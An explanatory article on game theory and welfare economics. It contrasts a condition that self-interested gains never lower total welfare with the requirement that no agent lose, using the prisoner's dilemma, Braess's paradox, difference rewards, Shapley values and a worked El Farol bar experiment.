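# Incentives aligned with total welfare, and the requirement that no agent lose

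## Agents, total welfare and what counts as a loss

When one agent in a group acts for its own benefit, economists and game theorists commonly judge the result in one of two ways. They add up what every agent gets and check whether the total rose or fell, or they check whether any agent ended up worse off. Each test gives a condition that a designer might place on a market, a tax, a set of traffic rules or a group of learning programs. Under the alignment condition, an agent that improves its own position never lowers the total. Under the no-loss condition, no change may leave any agent worse off. A change that leaves nobody worse off cannot lower the total, but a change can raise the total while leaving some agents worse off. A system can therefore satisfy the alignment condition even though some of its agents lose.

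### Agents and utilities

An agent is anything that chooses among actions and is better off under some outcomes than others, such as a commuter, a firm, a government, or a program that learns by trial and error. Its utility is a number attached to each outcome, higher for outcomes that are better for it. What one agent gets usually depends on what the others do, so game theorists describe a situation by listing the agents, their possible actions, and each agent's utility for every combination of actions. They call this description a game and the utilities its payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains how researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, use the same object under other names. In their terms, a payoff is the reward that one learner receives after all the learners have acted.

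Writers differ over what an agent's utility or payoff measures. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) use utility to mean how good a person's life is from that person's own point of view. They warn that this can diverge from what the person prefers, because people are sometimes altruistic, irrational or badly informed. In much of game theory, a payoff stands for whatever the agent is pursuing, selfish or not. The choice of definition affects who counts as having lost. A mother who gives up a holiday to pay for her son's lessons may get the outcome she prefers and still be worse off herself.

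Total welfare is a single number that an observer uses to judge the whole outcome, usually the sum of the agents' utilities: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Ranking outcomes by this sum is the utilitarian rule. The ranking doesn't depend on how utility is distributed, so two agents with 2 each count the same as one with 4 and one with 0. Blackorby and colleagues point out that a utilitarian may still care a good deal about how income is distributed. If a poor person gets more utility from a pound than a rich person does, transferring it to the poor person raises the sum.

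### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of self-interest working against the total is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing as defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to follow.

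*Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the game the payoffs below. We call the two agents Ada and Ben, and list Ada's utility first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 2, 2 (total 4) | 0, 3 (total 3) |
| Ada defects | 3, 0 (total 3) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

Suppose both start by cooperating and Ada then defects. Her utility rises from 2 to 3, Ben's falls from 2 to 0, and the total falls from 4 to 3. If Ben then defects too, his utility rises from 0 to 1, Ada's falls from 3 to 1, and the total falls to 2. Wolitzky observes that defecting raises the defector's utility by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

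Once both defect, neither can do better by switching alone, since a player who went back to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. An outcome where no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its own action is called a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. It leaves both Ada and Ben worse off than the outcome they started from, because each gained 1 by defecting and lost 2 when the other defected. Economists use the term negative externality for a harm to others that an agent doesn't count when choosing its action. Wolitzky's everyday example is the delay that each extra driver on a busy road causes the rest.

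### Two conditions applied to three changes

Ada's defection fails both conditions, so it cannot show where they differ. Comparing three possible changes makes the difference easier to see. In each, Ada does something that improves her own position, and the figures show how much she and Ben gain or lose.

| Ada, Ben | Total | Alignment condition | No-loss condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +2 | permits it | permits it |
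| +3, −1 | +2 | permits it | rules it out |
| +1, −3 | −2 | rules it out | rules it out |

The change (+3, −1) shows how the two conditions differ. Ada gains 3 and Ben loses 1, so total welfare W rises by 2, and a designer who cares only about the total has no reason to stop her, even though Ben is worse off. No one could detect Ben's loss from the totals alone, because (+1, +1) also raises W by 2.

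A transfer, which is a payment between agents or between an agent and an organiser, can sometimes make up for Ben's loss. If Ada gives Ben 2 of her 3, and what she gives up is worth as much to him as to her, the change (+3, −1) becomes (+1, +1). The Kaldor–Hicks argument is about whether she must actually pay him or whether it is enough that she could.

A transfer alone creates no net gain. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992) tells US federal agencies to exclude pure transfers when calculating a programme's net benefits, because the gain to those who receive the money matches the cost to those who pay. Agencies are to identify these transfers separately and discuss who gains and who pays. These instructions are currently in force because Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025)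 revoked the 2023 version of the circular and reinstated the 1992 text.

The alignment condition and the requirement that no agent lose differ most in zero-sum games, where one side's winnings are the other side's losses. Garrido-Merchán's example is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The total is zero whatever the players do. No player can lower it, so every move satisfies the alignment condition, but every improvement for one player is an equal loss for the other. If all the agents receive one common payoff, by contrast, any agent's gain is everyone's gain, so a self-interested move can breach neither condition.

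### The baseline

Whether an agent has lost depends on the baseline, which is the situation used for comparison. When Ben responds to Ada's defection by defecting too, he goes from 0 to 1. He has gained 1 compared with the moment before his move, but lost 1 compared with the mutual cooperation at the start of the game.

Public policy faces the same difficulty, because conditions change while a government is deciding what to do. Suppose a farmer earns 10 this year, would earn 6 next year as her well dries up, and will earn 8 if the state builds a canal. With the canal, she is 2 worse off than this year but 2 better off than she would be without it. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to count only the incremental effects of a policy, and to watch in particular for activity that would have happened anyway. By this method, the farmer gains 2 from the canal. This is a sensible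 way to isolate the canal's effect, but a farmer who thinks she is entitled to her earlier income of 10 may not accept it as the measure of whether she has lost.

### Pareto improvements and Pareto efficient outcomes

Readers often confuse two terms named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change from which at least one agent gains and none loses, such as (+1, +1). An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, so no agent can gain unless another loses. A change that leads to a Pareto efficient outcome is not necessarily a Pareto improvement, because some agents may lose from it.

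In the prisoner's dilemma, a move from an inefficient outcome to an efficient one can leave a player worse off. Three of the four outcomes are efficient. Any move from (2, 2) hurts at least one player, and any move from (3, 0) or (0, 3) hurts the player who has 3. Only mutual defection at (1, 1) is inefficient, since both players would gain from a move to (2, 2). Suppose that, starting from (1, 1), some authority compels Ben to cooperate while Ada goes on defecting. The outcome becomes (3, 0), which is efficient, and the total rises from 2 to 3, but Ben drops from 1 to 0.

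The outcome with the highest possible W is always Pareto efficient, because a Pareto improvement on it would give a still higher sum. But an efficient outcome may not have the highest total. For example, (3, 0) is efficient with a total of 3 when 4 is available. Proving that a scheme leads to the highest total therefore proves that its final outcome is efficient, but doesn't show whether any agent lost along the way.

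A rule that allowed only Pareto improvements would permit few changes, even if no one could object to those it did permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that most public policies hurt some groups for the benefit of others, and that the Pareto principle cannot rank them. Judging those policies requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and the most direct way to do that is to add utilities.

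### What adding utilities assumes

In the dilemma, Ada and Ben each compare only their own payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the game notes that none of the inequalities that define it compares one player's payoff with the other's. Nash equilibrium, Pareto improvement and the no-loss condition don't require such comparisons either, but total welfare does, because it adds the players' payoffs together.

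Whether a move satisfies the alignment condition can depend on the unit used to record each agent's utility. If we divide all of Ben's payoffs by four, he gets 0.5 instead of 2 when both cooperate and 0.75 instead of 3 when he alone defects. He ranks the outcomes as he did before and makes the same choices. But when Ada defects from mutual cooperation, she still gains 1 while Ben now loses only 0.5, so the total rises from 2.5 to 3. The move now satisfies the alignment condition, which it broke under the original payoffs. The no-loss condition rules the move out on either scale, because Ben loses on both.

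Blackorby and colleagues state that the utilitarian has to assume only that gains and losses are comparable between people, not that levels of utility are. Each agent's utility uᵢ may be replaced by aᵢ + b·uᵢ, where the constant aᵢ can differ between agents but the positive factor b must be the same for all. The new total is b·W plus a constant, so it ranks every pair of outcomes as W did. Adding 10 to all of Ben's original payoffs changes the totals before and after Ada's defection from 4 and 3 to 14 and 13, and the drop is still 1. The utilitarian therefore needs to know whether Ada's gain is bigger than Ben's loss, but not which of them is happier.

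Many economists have doubted that anyone can know even that. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* attributes the doubt to Lionel Robbins, who held in the 1930s that every mind is inscrutable to every other, and reports that most economists came to agree with him. Robbins later explained that he had not meant to rule out comparing people's welfare, only to make clear that doing so involves a value judgement. Against the stricter view, Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome might have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Hardly anyone finds that question hard, which suggests that rough comparisons are possible even where exact ones are not. *Welfare Economics* looks for a unit of comparison in Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive.

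Analysts mostly avoid the problem by using money. They add up the amounts each person would give up to obtain a benefit, known as willingness to pay. The Office of Management and Budget recommends this measure, with market prices as the starting point. Money is useful here because it has one unit for everybody, people reveal something about their willingness to pay whenever they buy things, and a payment takes from one person exactly what it gives another.

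Money is still an imperfect stand-in for utility, because a pound does not matter equally to everyone. To set the rate for discounting future benefits, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption of 1.0. This means that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to consumption, so a small sum is worth four times as much to someone who consumes a quarter as much. Suppose that a project is worth £300 to someone who spends £80,000 a year and costs £100 to someone who spends £20,000. The total rises by £200 in money, but it falls when weighted by the Treasury's figure, because the poorer person's loss counts as 400 against a gain of 300. The guidance also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, which would make the value of an extra pound fall faster as consumption rises.

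Summed willingness to pay thus gives more weight to people who have more money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on economic justice criticises it for this. Governments deal with this bias in different ways. The American circular acknowledges that its net figure does not usually reflect effects on the distribution of income, and leaves those for separate discussion. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines a proposal's social value as covering everything that affects people's wellbeing, including distributional effects.

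## The alignment condition: an agent's own gain never lowers the total

Much of the exact work on the alignment condition comes from engineering. In the late 1990s a group at NASA's Ames Research Center wanted to run large systems, such as communication networks and constellations of satellites, with a separate learning program in each part and little or no central control. The designer starts with a total that rates how well the whole system has done, and must then choose each program's reward so that programs that are good at raising their own rewards also raise the total. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call a system with this property "factored". The total, which they call "world utility", can be any measure the designer cares about, such as the traffic a network carries, and need not be a sum of the agents' utilities.

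### The definition

Take two possible histories, x and y, that differ at the start only in what agent i does. The system is factored if, for every agent and every such pair,

sgn[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] = sgn[W(x) − W(y)],

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The agent's utility and total welfare W therefore rise together, fall together or both stay where they are. Because x and y are whole histories, the comparison includes delayed effects, among them the ways in which other agents later react. Only the starting states of the other agents stay the same.

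The alignment condition is a little weaker. It requires only that an agent's gain never comes with a fall in W. Because it applies to every pair of actions, in both directions, it also rules out cases where a sacrifice by Ada would raise W. If Ada would lose 1 from a move that raises W by 4, then the reverse move would gain her 1 and lower W by 4, which the condition forbids.

The two versions differ only when one quantity changes and the other doesn't. Matching pennies meets the one-way condition because its total is always zero, but it isn't factored, since a player can gain without any rise in W. An official on a fixed salary also meets the one-way condition, because nothing she does changes her pay, but she has no reason to raise W either. If every agent were paid like her, every outcome would be a Nash equilibrium, including the one with the lowest W. The two-way condition excludes such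 cases and ensures that an agent's best action, given what the others do, is also best for W.

Wolpert and Tumer measure how well an agent has chosen by the share of its possible actions that would have left it no better off. In a factored system, this score is the same whether they compute it from the agent's own utility or from W. They conclude that replacing an agent's learning program with a more capable one improves the total, as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

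### What the condition leaves out

The definition compares the acting agent's utility with W and has no term for any other agent's utility. Wolpert and Tumer write that the side effects of one agent's gain "can have arbitrarily adverse effects on other private utilities". In the companion paper *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer call the definition "carefully crafted" and point out that it doesn't concern the utilities of agents other than the one that changes.

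Suppose W is the sum of utilities, and an action by Ada raises her utility by 1, lowers Ben's by 1,000 and raises that of a third agent, Cy, by 1,000. W and Ada's utility both rise by 1, so a factored system permits the action. The total gains must at least equal Ben's loss, but that loss can be any size. If W is some other measure, such as the traffic a network carries, Ben can lose without any other agent gaining from it.

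The agent who gains and the agent who loses can even be the same person at different times. Wolpert and Tumer treat one person at different times as having separate utilities, and imagine someone who cares much more about the near future than the distant one. Living extravagantly now may then be right by that person's own overall measure, even though it leaves them worse off later.

### Why adding up utilities is not enough

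Making W the sum of the agents' utilities does not ensure that selfish behaviour serves it. If every agent does at least as well in one history as in another, W is at least as high too. Wolpert and Tumer call this property weak triviality, and every sum of utilities has it, because adding up numbers that have not fallen cannot give a smaller total. But a selfish agent looks for changes that help itself, and weak triviality does not apply when those changes leave another agent worse off.

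Road traffic shows how badly this can turn out. In an example from *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002), six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where the delay is 10 units per driver on it, and a wide road, where the delay is 50 units plus 1 per driver. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83. The authorities then build a link between the two narrow roads, with a delay of 10 units plus 1 per driver, and drivers begin to switch to it.

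| | Cost to each driver | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the link opens | six pay 83 | 498 |
| One driver switches to the link | one pays 81, two pay 82, three pay 93 | 524 |
| A second driver switches, from the other route | six pay 92 | 552 |

The first driver to switch shortens their own travel time by 2 but raises the total by 26, because three others must share their narrow road with an extra car. The second shortens theirs by 1 and raises the total by 28. After that, no driver can save time by switching, and each of the six has a travel time 9 higher than before the link existed. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey slower.

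The system is weakly trivial throughout. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the link, each would gain and the total would improve, as this property implies. But each driver chooses alone, and each switch in the table violates the alignment condition.

Wolpert and Tumer identify a setting where weak triviality is sufficient. Traders in a market can sign binding contracts, and each trader's utility depends only on the goods it holds. If traders refuse any deal that isn't certain to make them better off, every deal meets the no-loss condition, and W cannot fall below its starting value.

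### How to build an aligned reward

The simplest way to make a system factored is to give every agent W as its reward. No agent can then gain unless the total rises. Game theorists call this a common-payoff or identical-interest game, and engineers often call it a team game.

A second way is to give agent i a difference reward, Rᵢ = W − Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is any quantity that the agent's own action cannot affect. The proof that this is aligned takes one line. If the agent changes its action and moves the system from x to y, its reward changes by

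[W(y) − Dᵢ] − [W(x) − Dᵢ] = W(y) − W(x).

The two changes are equal, so they have the same sign. Wolpert and Tumer also prove more generally that a system is factored if and only if each agent's reward is an increasing function of W whose other inputs the agent cannot influence. A reward of 3W − Dᵢ would therefore work equally well. Groves payments, which economists designed to make people report their preferences truthfully, apply the same construction to money.

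The best-known difference reward is the wonderful life utility. To calculate Ada's, the designer takes the record of what happened, replaces everything her action affected with some fixed value, calculates W for the altered record, and subtracts that from the actual W. If the fixed value represents her absence, the reward is roughly the difference her existence made, which is why it is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*. The altered record can describe something that could never have happened, so the designer doesn't have to simulate how the others would have behaved without Ada. The designer needs only the formula for W, the record, and a list of what she affected.

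That list can be hard to draw up. In their work on routing, Wolpert and Tumer roughly estimated what each router affected, leaving out, for example, how one router's choices changed what the others learned. A reward based on such an estimate is only approximately aligned.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, let the fixed value be defection. Ada's difference reward is then the actual W minus what W would have been if she had defected.

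| Ada, Ben | W | Ada's difference reward | Ada's own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates, cooperates | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| defects, cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| cooperates, defects | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| defects, defects | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Ada gets a higher reward by cooperating, whatever Ben does, under both W and the difference reward. The last column shows her original payoff, which is her own stake in the outcome. Cooperating always lowers this payoff by 1. If Ben defects and Ada switches from defecting to cooperating, her reward and W both rise by 1, but her original payoff falls from 1 to 0.

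A program's only stake is the reward its designer gives it, so the last column may not matter to an engineer. Wolpert and Tumer contrast a regulator, who has to add incentives to what people already want, with the designer of a group of programs, who can choose everything the programs pursue. But when a program acts for a person, that person still has a stake. The routing paper replaces the cost to a router's own traffic with a new goal, and Wolpert and Tumer say they are not separately concerned with how the new goal relates to that cost. A customer whose packets take the slower path is worse off.

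### Learnability

W is itself a simple, aligned reward, so the reason to subtract anything from it is to help agents learn. In the table, W can be 3 whether Ada cooperates or defects. If Ben's behaviour varies and she cannot see it, she cannot tell from a single reward of 3 whether she chose well. Her difference reward is 1 whenever she cooperates and 0 whenever she defects, so she could learn what to do from two rounds.

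Wolpert and Tumer call this property learnability. In its simplest form it is a ratio of two sensitivities:

learnability of Rᵢ = (how strongly Rᵢ responds to agent i's action) ÷ (how strongly Rᵢ responds to everyone else's actions).

They measure each response by the length of a vector of partial derivatives. The numerator is the signal the agent is trying to detect, and the denominator is the noise. Subtracting Dᵢ doesn't change the signal, because Dᵢ doesn't depend on the agent's action, but a well-chosen Dᵢ cancels much of the noise.

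Suppose 101 agents each choose a number and W is the sum of the numbers. If an agent's reward is W, its sensitivity is 1 to the agent's own number and √100 = 10 to the other hundred numbers combined, so its learnability is 1/10 = 0.1. Subtracting the sum of the other numbers leaves only the agent's own number, which removes the noise from the others. In real systems, one agent's effect can rarely be separated from the others' this completely. In an experiment with simulated visitors to a bar, Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of the difference reward at about 11 times that of W.

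A reward equal to W also requires someone to measure the whole system's performance and report it to every agent. Wolpert and Tumer note that this is usually infeasible in a large network.

A designer can remove only so much noise from an agent's reward. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the agent's own action, but the best action for W often depends on what others are doing. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, one agent sets x, another sets y, and W = x·y. Raising x increases W when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so a reward based only on x can't be aligned with W in both cases. They advise designers to compromise, and to put more weight on alignment as the system gets close to an equilibrium, so that it doesn't settle at the wrong point.

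The same difficulty recurs in training groups of language models, where researchers call it credit assignment. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) attributes it to shared rewards and complex interactions between agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that credit has to be divided across agents as well as over time, because a typical system has one model that plans and assigns work and several others that carry it out.

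*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that runs of Kimi's Agent Swarm, a system of cooperating language-model agents, involve up to 1,500 coordinated steps. One reward at the end of such a run gives very little information about any single decision. The survey also notes that a few messages between agents may matter far more than the rest, and discusses methods that estimate what would have happened without a particular message. These methods use the same reasoning as the difference reward.

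Some of the new rewards are easier to learn from but no longer guarantee alignment. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method that adds together a shared reward for a correct final answer, a credit for each agent's own contribution, and a reward for using tools well. The shared reward is aligned by construction if W is the accuracy of the answer, but the tool-use reward is not, because an agent might raise it without improving the answer. SHARP bases the individual credit on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a total among contributors, and such shares can also be misaligned.

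### What an aligned system can still get wrong

In a factored system, an outcome is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no single agent can raise W by changing its own action. The outcome with the highest W is therefore an equilibrium, but a system can also settle at an equilibrium where W is far below its maximum.

Suppose Ada and Ben each choose A or B and both receive the same payoff: 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The game is perfectly aligned. But once both have chosen B, switching alone would lower the payoff from 5 to 0, so neither switches. Switching together would double W and benefit both, so (B, B) isn't even Pareto efficient. UC Santa Barbara's lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games* give a larger common-payoff game with the same defect, in which each player gets 9 in one equilibrium and 4 in another.

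Difference rewards leave (B, B) as an equilibrium, because subtracting a quantity that Ada cannot affect doesn't change her ranking of A and B. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. If Ada thinks Ben will choose A with probability q, she expects 10q from A and 5(1 − q) from B, so she does better with A only when q is greater than 1/3. Two learners that happen to start with B may never find out that both would do better with A.

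Simultaneous changes can also fail to raise W, even when each change alone would raise it. At (A, B), where the payoff is 0, Ada could raise W to 5 by switching to B, and Ben could raise it to 10 by switching to A. If both switch at once, they reach (B, A), where the payoff is still 0. The definition of a factored system covers changes by one agent at a time, as Wolpert and colleagues say, and does not cover combinations of changes.

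These cases limit Wolpert and Tumer's claim in the routing paper that a factored system can have no tragedy of the commons, where each agent's pursuit of its own interest leaves the group worse off. The claim is right if it means that no agent gains by lowering W, but that doesn't guarantee that the agents reach a good total.

A designer who wants a guarantee about the total needs to assume more about W. *Compensation Design* (2026) uses Vetta's 2002 work as a central reference point. That work limits how far an equilibrium can fall below the best outcome when each agent's reward is roughly its marginal contribution. The limits apply when W is submodular, meaning that an addition is worth less the more is already there. The game with A and B has the opposite property, because the first agent to choose A produces nothing and the second produces the whole 10.

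### Potential games

Game theorists arrived at a related idea by asking which games are sure to have an equilibrium. A game is a potential game if a single function φ of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as an agent's utility does whenever that agent alone changes its action. When selfish agents move one at a time, each move therefore raises φ, even if no agent knows that φ exists. If the game has finitely many outcomes, the agents must eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium.

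Difference rewards turn any system into a potential game in which φ is W. In other potential games, φ may have little to do with total welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so the number of players who defect is a potential. It rises from 0 to 1 to 2 as Ada and Ben defect in turn, while W falls from 4 to 3 to 2. The UC Santa Barbara notes derive the same potential for a version with slightly different payoffs.

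Congestion games, in which the cost of using a road or network link depends only on how many agents use it, are always potential games. Let c(k) be the cost to each user when k agents use a road. A road with n users contributes n·c(n) to the total cost but only c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) to the potential. A driver who switches routes to lower their own cost also lowers the potential.

Two drivers each choose between two roads. The short road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes each if both do. The long road always takes 25 minutes.

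| | Total minutes | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| One driver on each road | 10 + 25 = 35 | 10 + 25 = 35 |
| Both on the short road | 20 + 20 = 40 | 10 + 20 = 30 |

The driver on the long road saves 5 minutes by switching to the short one, and the potential falls by 5. The other driver loses 10 minutes, so total travel time rises by 5. The potential includes the newcomer's own travel time but not the delay the newcomer causes the other driver. Agents can thus improve their own positions at every step and reach a stable outcome while lowering total welfare.

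### Rewards that must add up to the total

Difference rewards have another drawback when they are real payments, because they generally don't sum to W. If two agents each receive W, the designer pays out twice what the system produced. With other choices of Dᵢ, the rewards can add up to far less than W. In the literature on utility design, a rule is budget-balanced if the agents' rewards always sum to W.

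Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, prove that budget balance conflicts with alignment when reward rules are local and scalable. A rule is local if an agent's reward depends only on the resource it uses and on who else uses it, and scalable if it can be used in many different systems. A budget-balanced rule with both properties cannot guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium.

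A small example shows where the conflict comes from. Surveying the north field is worth 10, whether one person does it or two. Surveying the south field is worth 4, and only Ben can reach it. The best plan sends Ada north and Ben south, for a total of 14. If both went north and split the 10 equally, each would get 5. Ben would get only 4 in the south, so he goes north. He gains 1, Ada drops from 10 to 5, and W falls from 14 to 10.

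An unequal split has the same problem in a different case. A rule that gave Ada most of the north field's value would keep Ben in the south, but it would fail if Ada were the one who could reach the south field. The shares must add up to 10, so at least one of them gets 5 or more, and a local rule cannot depend on what else that person could be doing.

A difference reward solves Ben's problem. He adds nothing in the north if Ada is already there, so he would receive 0 for going and 4 for staying. But if both went north, each would receive 0, because the survey would still be worth 10 with only one of them there. The rewards would sum to 0 even though W is 10.

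Marden and Wierman also prove that rules in the same class can guarantee that an equilibrium exists only by computing a Shapley value, which gives each agent its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have arrived. In the north field, whoever arrives first adds 10 and whoever arrives second adds 0, so each gets an average of 5. This rule is budget-balanced, and here it produces the equal split that drew Ben away from the south field.

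The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. With 20 agents on one resource, an exact calculation for a single agent requires considering 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible groups of the others. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) discusses versions that give agents unequal weights or rank them in priority classes, so a designer has some choice among budget-balanced rules. It also confirms that rewards based on marginal contribution guarantee an equilibrium for any welfare function, but sacrifice budget balance.

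As a partial solution, Marden and Wierman show that a designer can overcome both limits by adding a state to the game, an extra variable that the agents' rewards may depend on. When the agents are programs, the conflict may not matter, since a reward is only a number in a training procedure and nobody has to fund it.

It matters more when the agents are people or firms who have to be paid and who bear private costs for taking part. *Compensation Design* studies payments that must stay within a budget whichever agents take part, under a rule that cannot depend on the agents' costs because the designer doesn't know them. Under these restrictions, the Shapley rule can lose even its guarantee of stability, since a pure Nash equilibrium (a set of definite choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own) may not exist.

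## A worked experiment: who loses when rewards serve the whole

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy when it is fairly empty and dislike when it is full. Each week they decide independently whether to go, knowing only past attendance. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that this decision is hard because low attendance leads more people to expect a quiet night, so more turn up. In 1999 Wolpert and colleagues used a version of the bar to test difference rewards. Their learning programs were simple by today's standards, but the researchers published the formula for total welfare, so it is possible to work out how each agent fared.

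### The bar and its three rewards

Every week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to attend. They can't stay at home. A night with y agents is worth

φ(y) = y·exp(−y/6),

and total welfare W is the sum over the seven nights. A night is worth most, 2.21, when six agents attend. With 24 agents its value drops to 0.44, and with 132 it is almost zero. Forty-two agents would be enough to put six on every night, and Wolpert and colleagues deliberately used four times that number.

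Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night. After a visit, it moves that night's estimate towards the reward it received. It then picks its next night at random, favouring nights with higher estimates, and its choices become less random over time.

The researchers compared three rewards with the same learning method. Under equal shares, each agent receives its night's value divided by the number attending, or exp(−y/6). *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, calls this the "naive" choice. The second reward gives every agent W. The third, the difference reward, gives each agent W minus what W would be if that agent were absent. The agent's absence would change only its own night, so the reward equals φ(y) − φ(y − 1), which the agent can calculate from that night's attendance alone.

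### What the agents learned to do

Wolpert and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs. Agents rewarded with W and agents given the difference reward both reached the best possible total, but the W agents took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the others. In a second version of the problem, where only one night had any value, the W agents took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as the others. Wolpert and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference reward's higher learnability.

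Equal shares produced a poor total that got worse as the agents learned. Each agent kept moving to quieter nights until there were none left, which happens when every night has 24 agents. In a typical example from week 2,000, the agents had spread themselves evenly over the week and W averaged 3.25, slightly below the average of about 3.50 that the formula gives for agents who pick their nights at random.

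At the same point, agents rewarded with W had reached a W of 6.01 and were still improving. Agents given the difference reward had reached an average W of 13.05, with six agents attending on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

The formula gives 3.08 for exactly 24 agents a night and 13.24 for the uneven arrangement. The reported averages differ a little from these values, probably because attendance varies randomly. Small departures from 24 a night raise the total on average, and small departures from six lower it.

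### Who gained and who lost

Wolpert and colleagues report the totals and the attendance on each night, but not what each agent got. The individual figures below are calculated from their formula.

| | Even spread: all 168 agents | Uneven spread: 36 agents on quiet nights | Uneven spread: 132 agents on the crowded night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night attended | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.0000000003 |
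| Difference reward | −0.058 | 0.034 | almost 0 |
| Total welfare W | 3.08 | 13.24 | 13.24 |

If each agent is credited with an equal share of the value of the night it attends, 36 agents get twenty times as much under the uneven spread as under the even one. The other 132, nearly four in five, lose almost all of theirs. The 36 gain a total of 12.58 and the 132 lose a total of 2.42, so W rises by just over 10.

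The higher total doesn't require anyone to lose. If the agents could divide the 13.24 equally, each would get about 0.079, more than four times its share under the even spread. They could also reach that average by taking turns, without transferring rewards. There are 36 quiet places for 168 agents, so each agent could have one for three weeks out of every fourteen.

W is the same whichever agents have the quiet nights, so neither W nor the difference reward gives the agents a reason to take turns. The published attendance figures don't show whether individual agents changed places, but their choices became less random over time, so most of them probably settled on one night.

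The losses come from crowding. With only 42 agents, an equal split would put six on each night. That split would also give the highest W, so no agent would have to lose to maximize the total.

In the version where only one night has value, the losses are tiny. That night is worth 7·y·exp(−y/6) in total when y agents attend. If attendees share this equally, every agent does better by attending, however many others do. If all 168 attend, each gets about five trillionths. In the best arrangement, six agents attend and get 2.58 each, while the other 162 get nothing. Those 162 agents are worse off, which violates the no-loss condition, but few people would call losing five trillionths a sacrifice.

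### Why no crowded agent moves

Suppose that 24 agents attend every night and one of them switches to another night. The 23 agents it leaves behind each gain about 0.003. The mover and the 24 agents it joins each lose slightly less than that. W and the mover's difference reward both rise by 0.006. The agent has learned to accept a smaller share because its reward no longer depends on that share. As more agents make similar moves, some nights empty and others fill up.

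When 132 agents share one night, one agent more or less barely changes that night's value. If one of them moved to a night with six agents, the value of that night would fall from 2.21 to 2.18. The mover's difference reward would drop from about zero to −0.027, so it stays. The agents on quiet nights also stay, because a night's value would fall from 2.21 to 2.17 if it went from six agents to five.

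Under equal shares, the same crowded agent would move at once. Its share would rise from almost nothing to 0.31, while each of the six agents already at its destination would lose about 0.056. Their combined loss of 0.34 is slightly larger than the newcomer's gain, so the move lowers W.

### Designed reward and own stake

Measured by the difference reward, all 168 agents are better off under the uneven spread, so the no-loss condition holds. Even the 132 crowded agents rise from −0.058 to about zero. But those 132 lose nearly all of their share of the night they attend, so the condition fails if that share is the measure.

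The equal share is a reasonable measure of an agent's own stake here. Wolpert and colleagues describe the original bar problem as one in which greedy agents pursue this share, and they define W as the sum of the shares. The loss also depends on the baseline. If agents could stay at home and doing so were worth zero, a crowded agent would be no worse off than at home.

The equal share may mean nothing for a component of a machine. Wolpert and Tumer suggest using their methods to control radar antenna elements or the parts of a chemical plant. If 132 radar elements contribute almost nothing, the owner may have bought too many, but no one has been wronged. Engineers often give such components one shared payoff. Garrido-Merchán points out that the Pareto efficient outcomes are then exactly those with the highest total, so the designer has an unambiguous objective.

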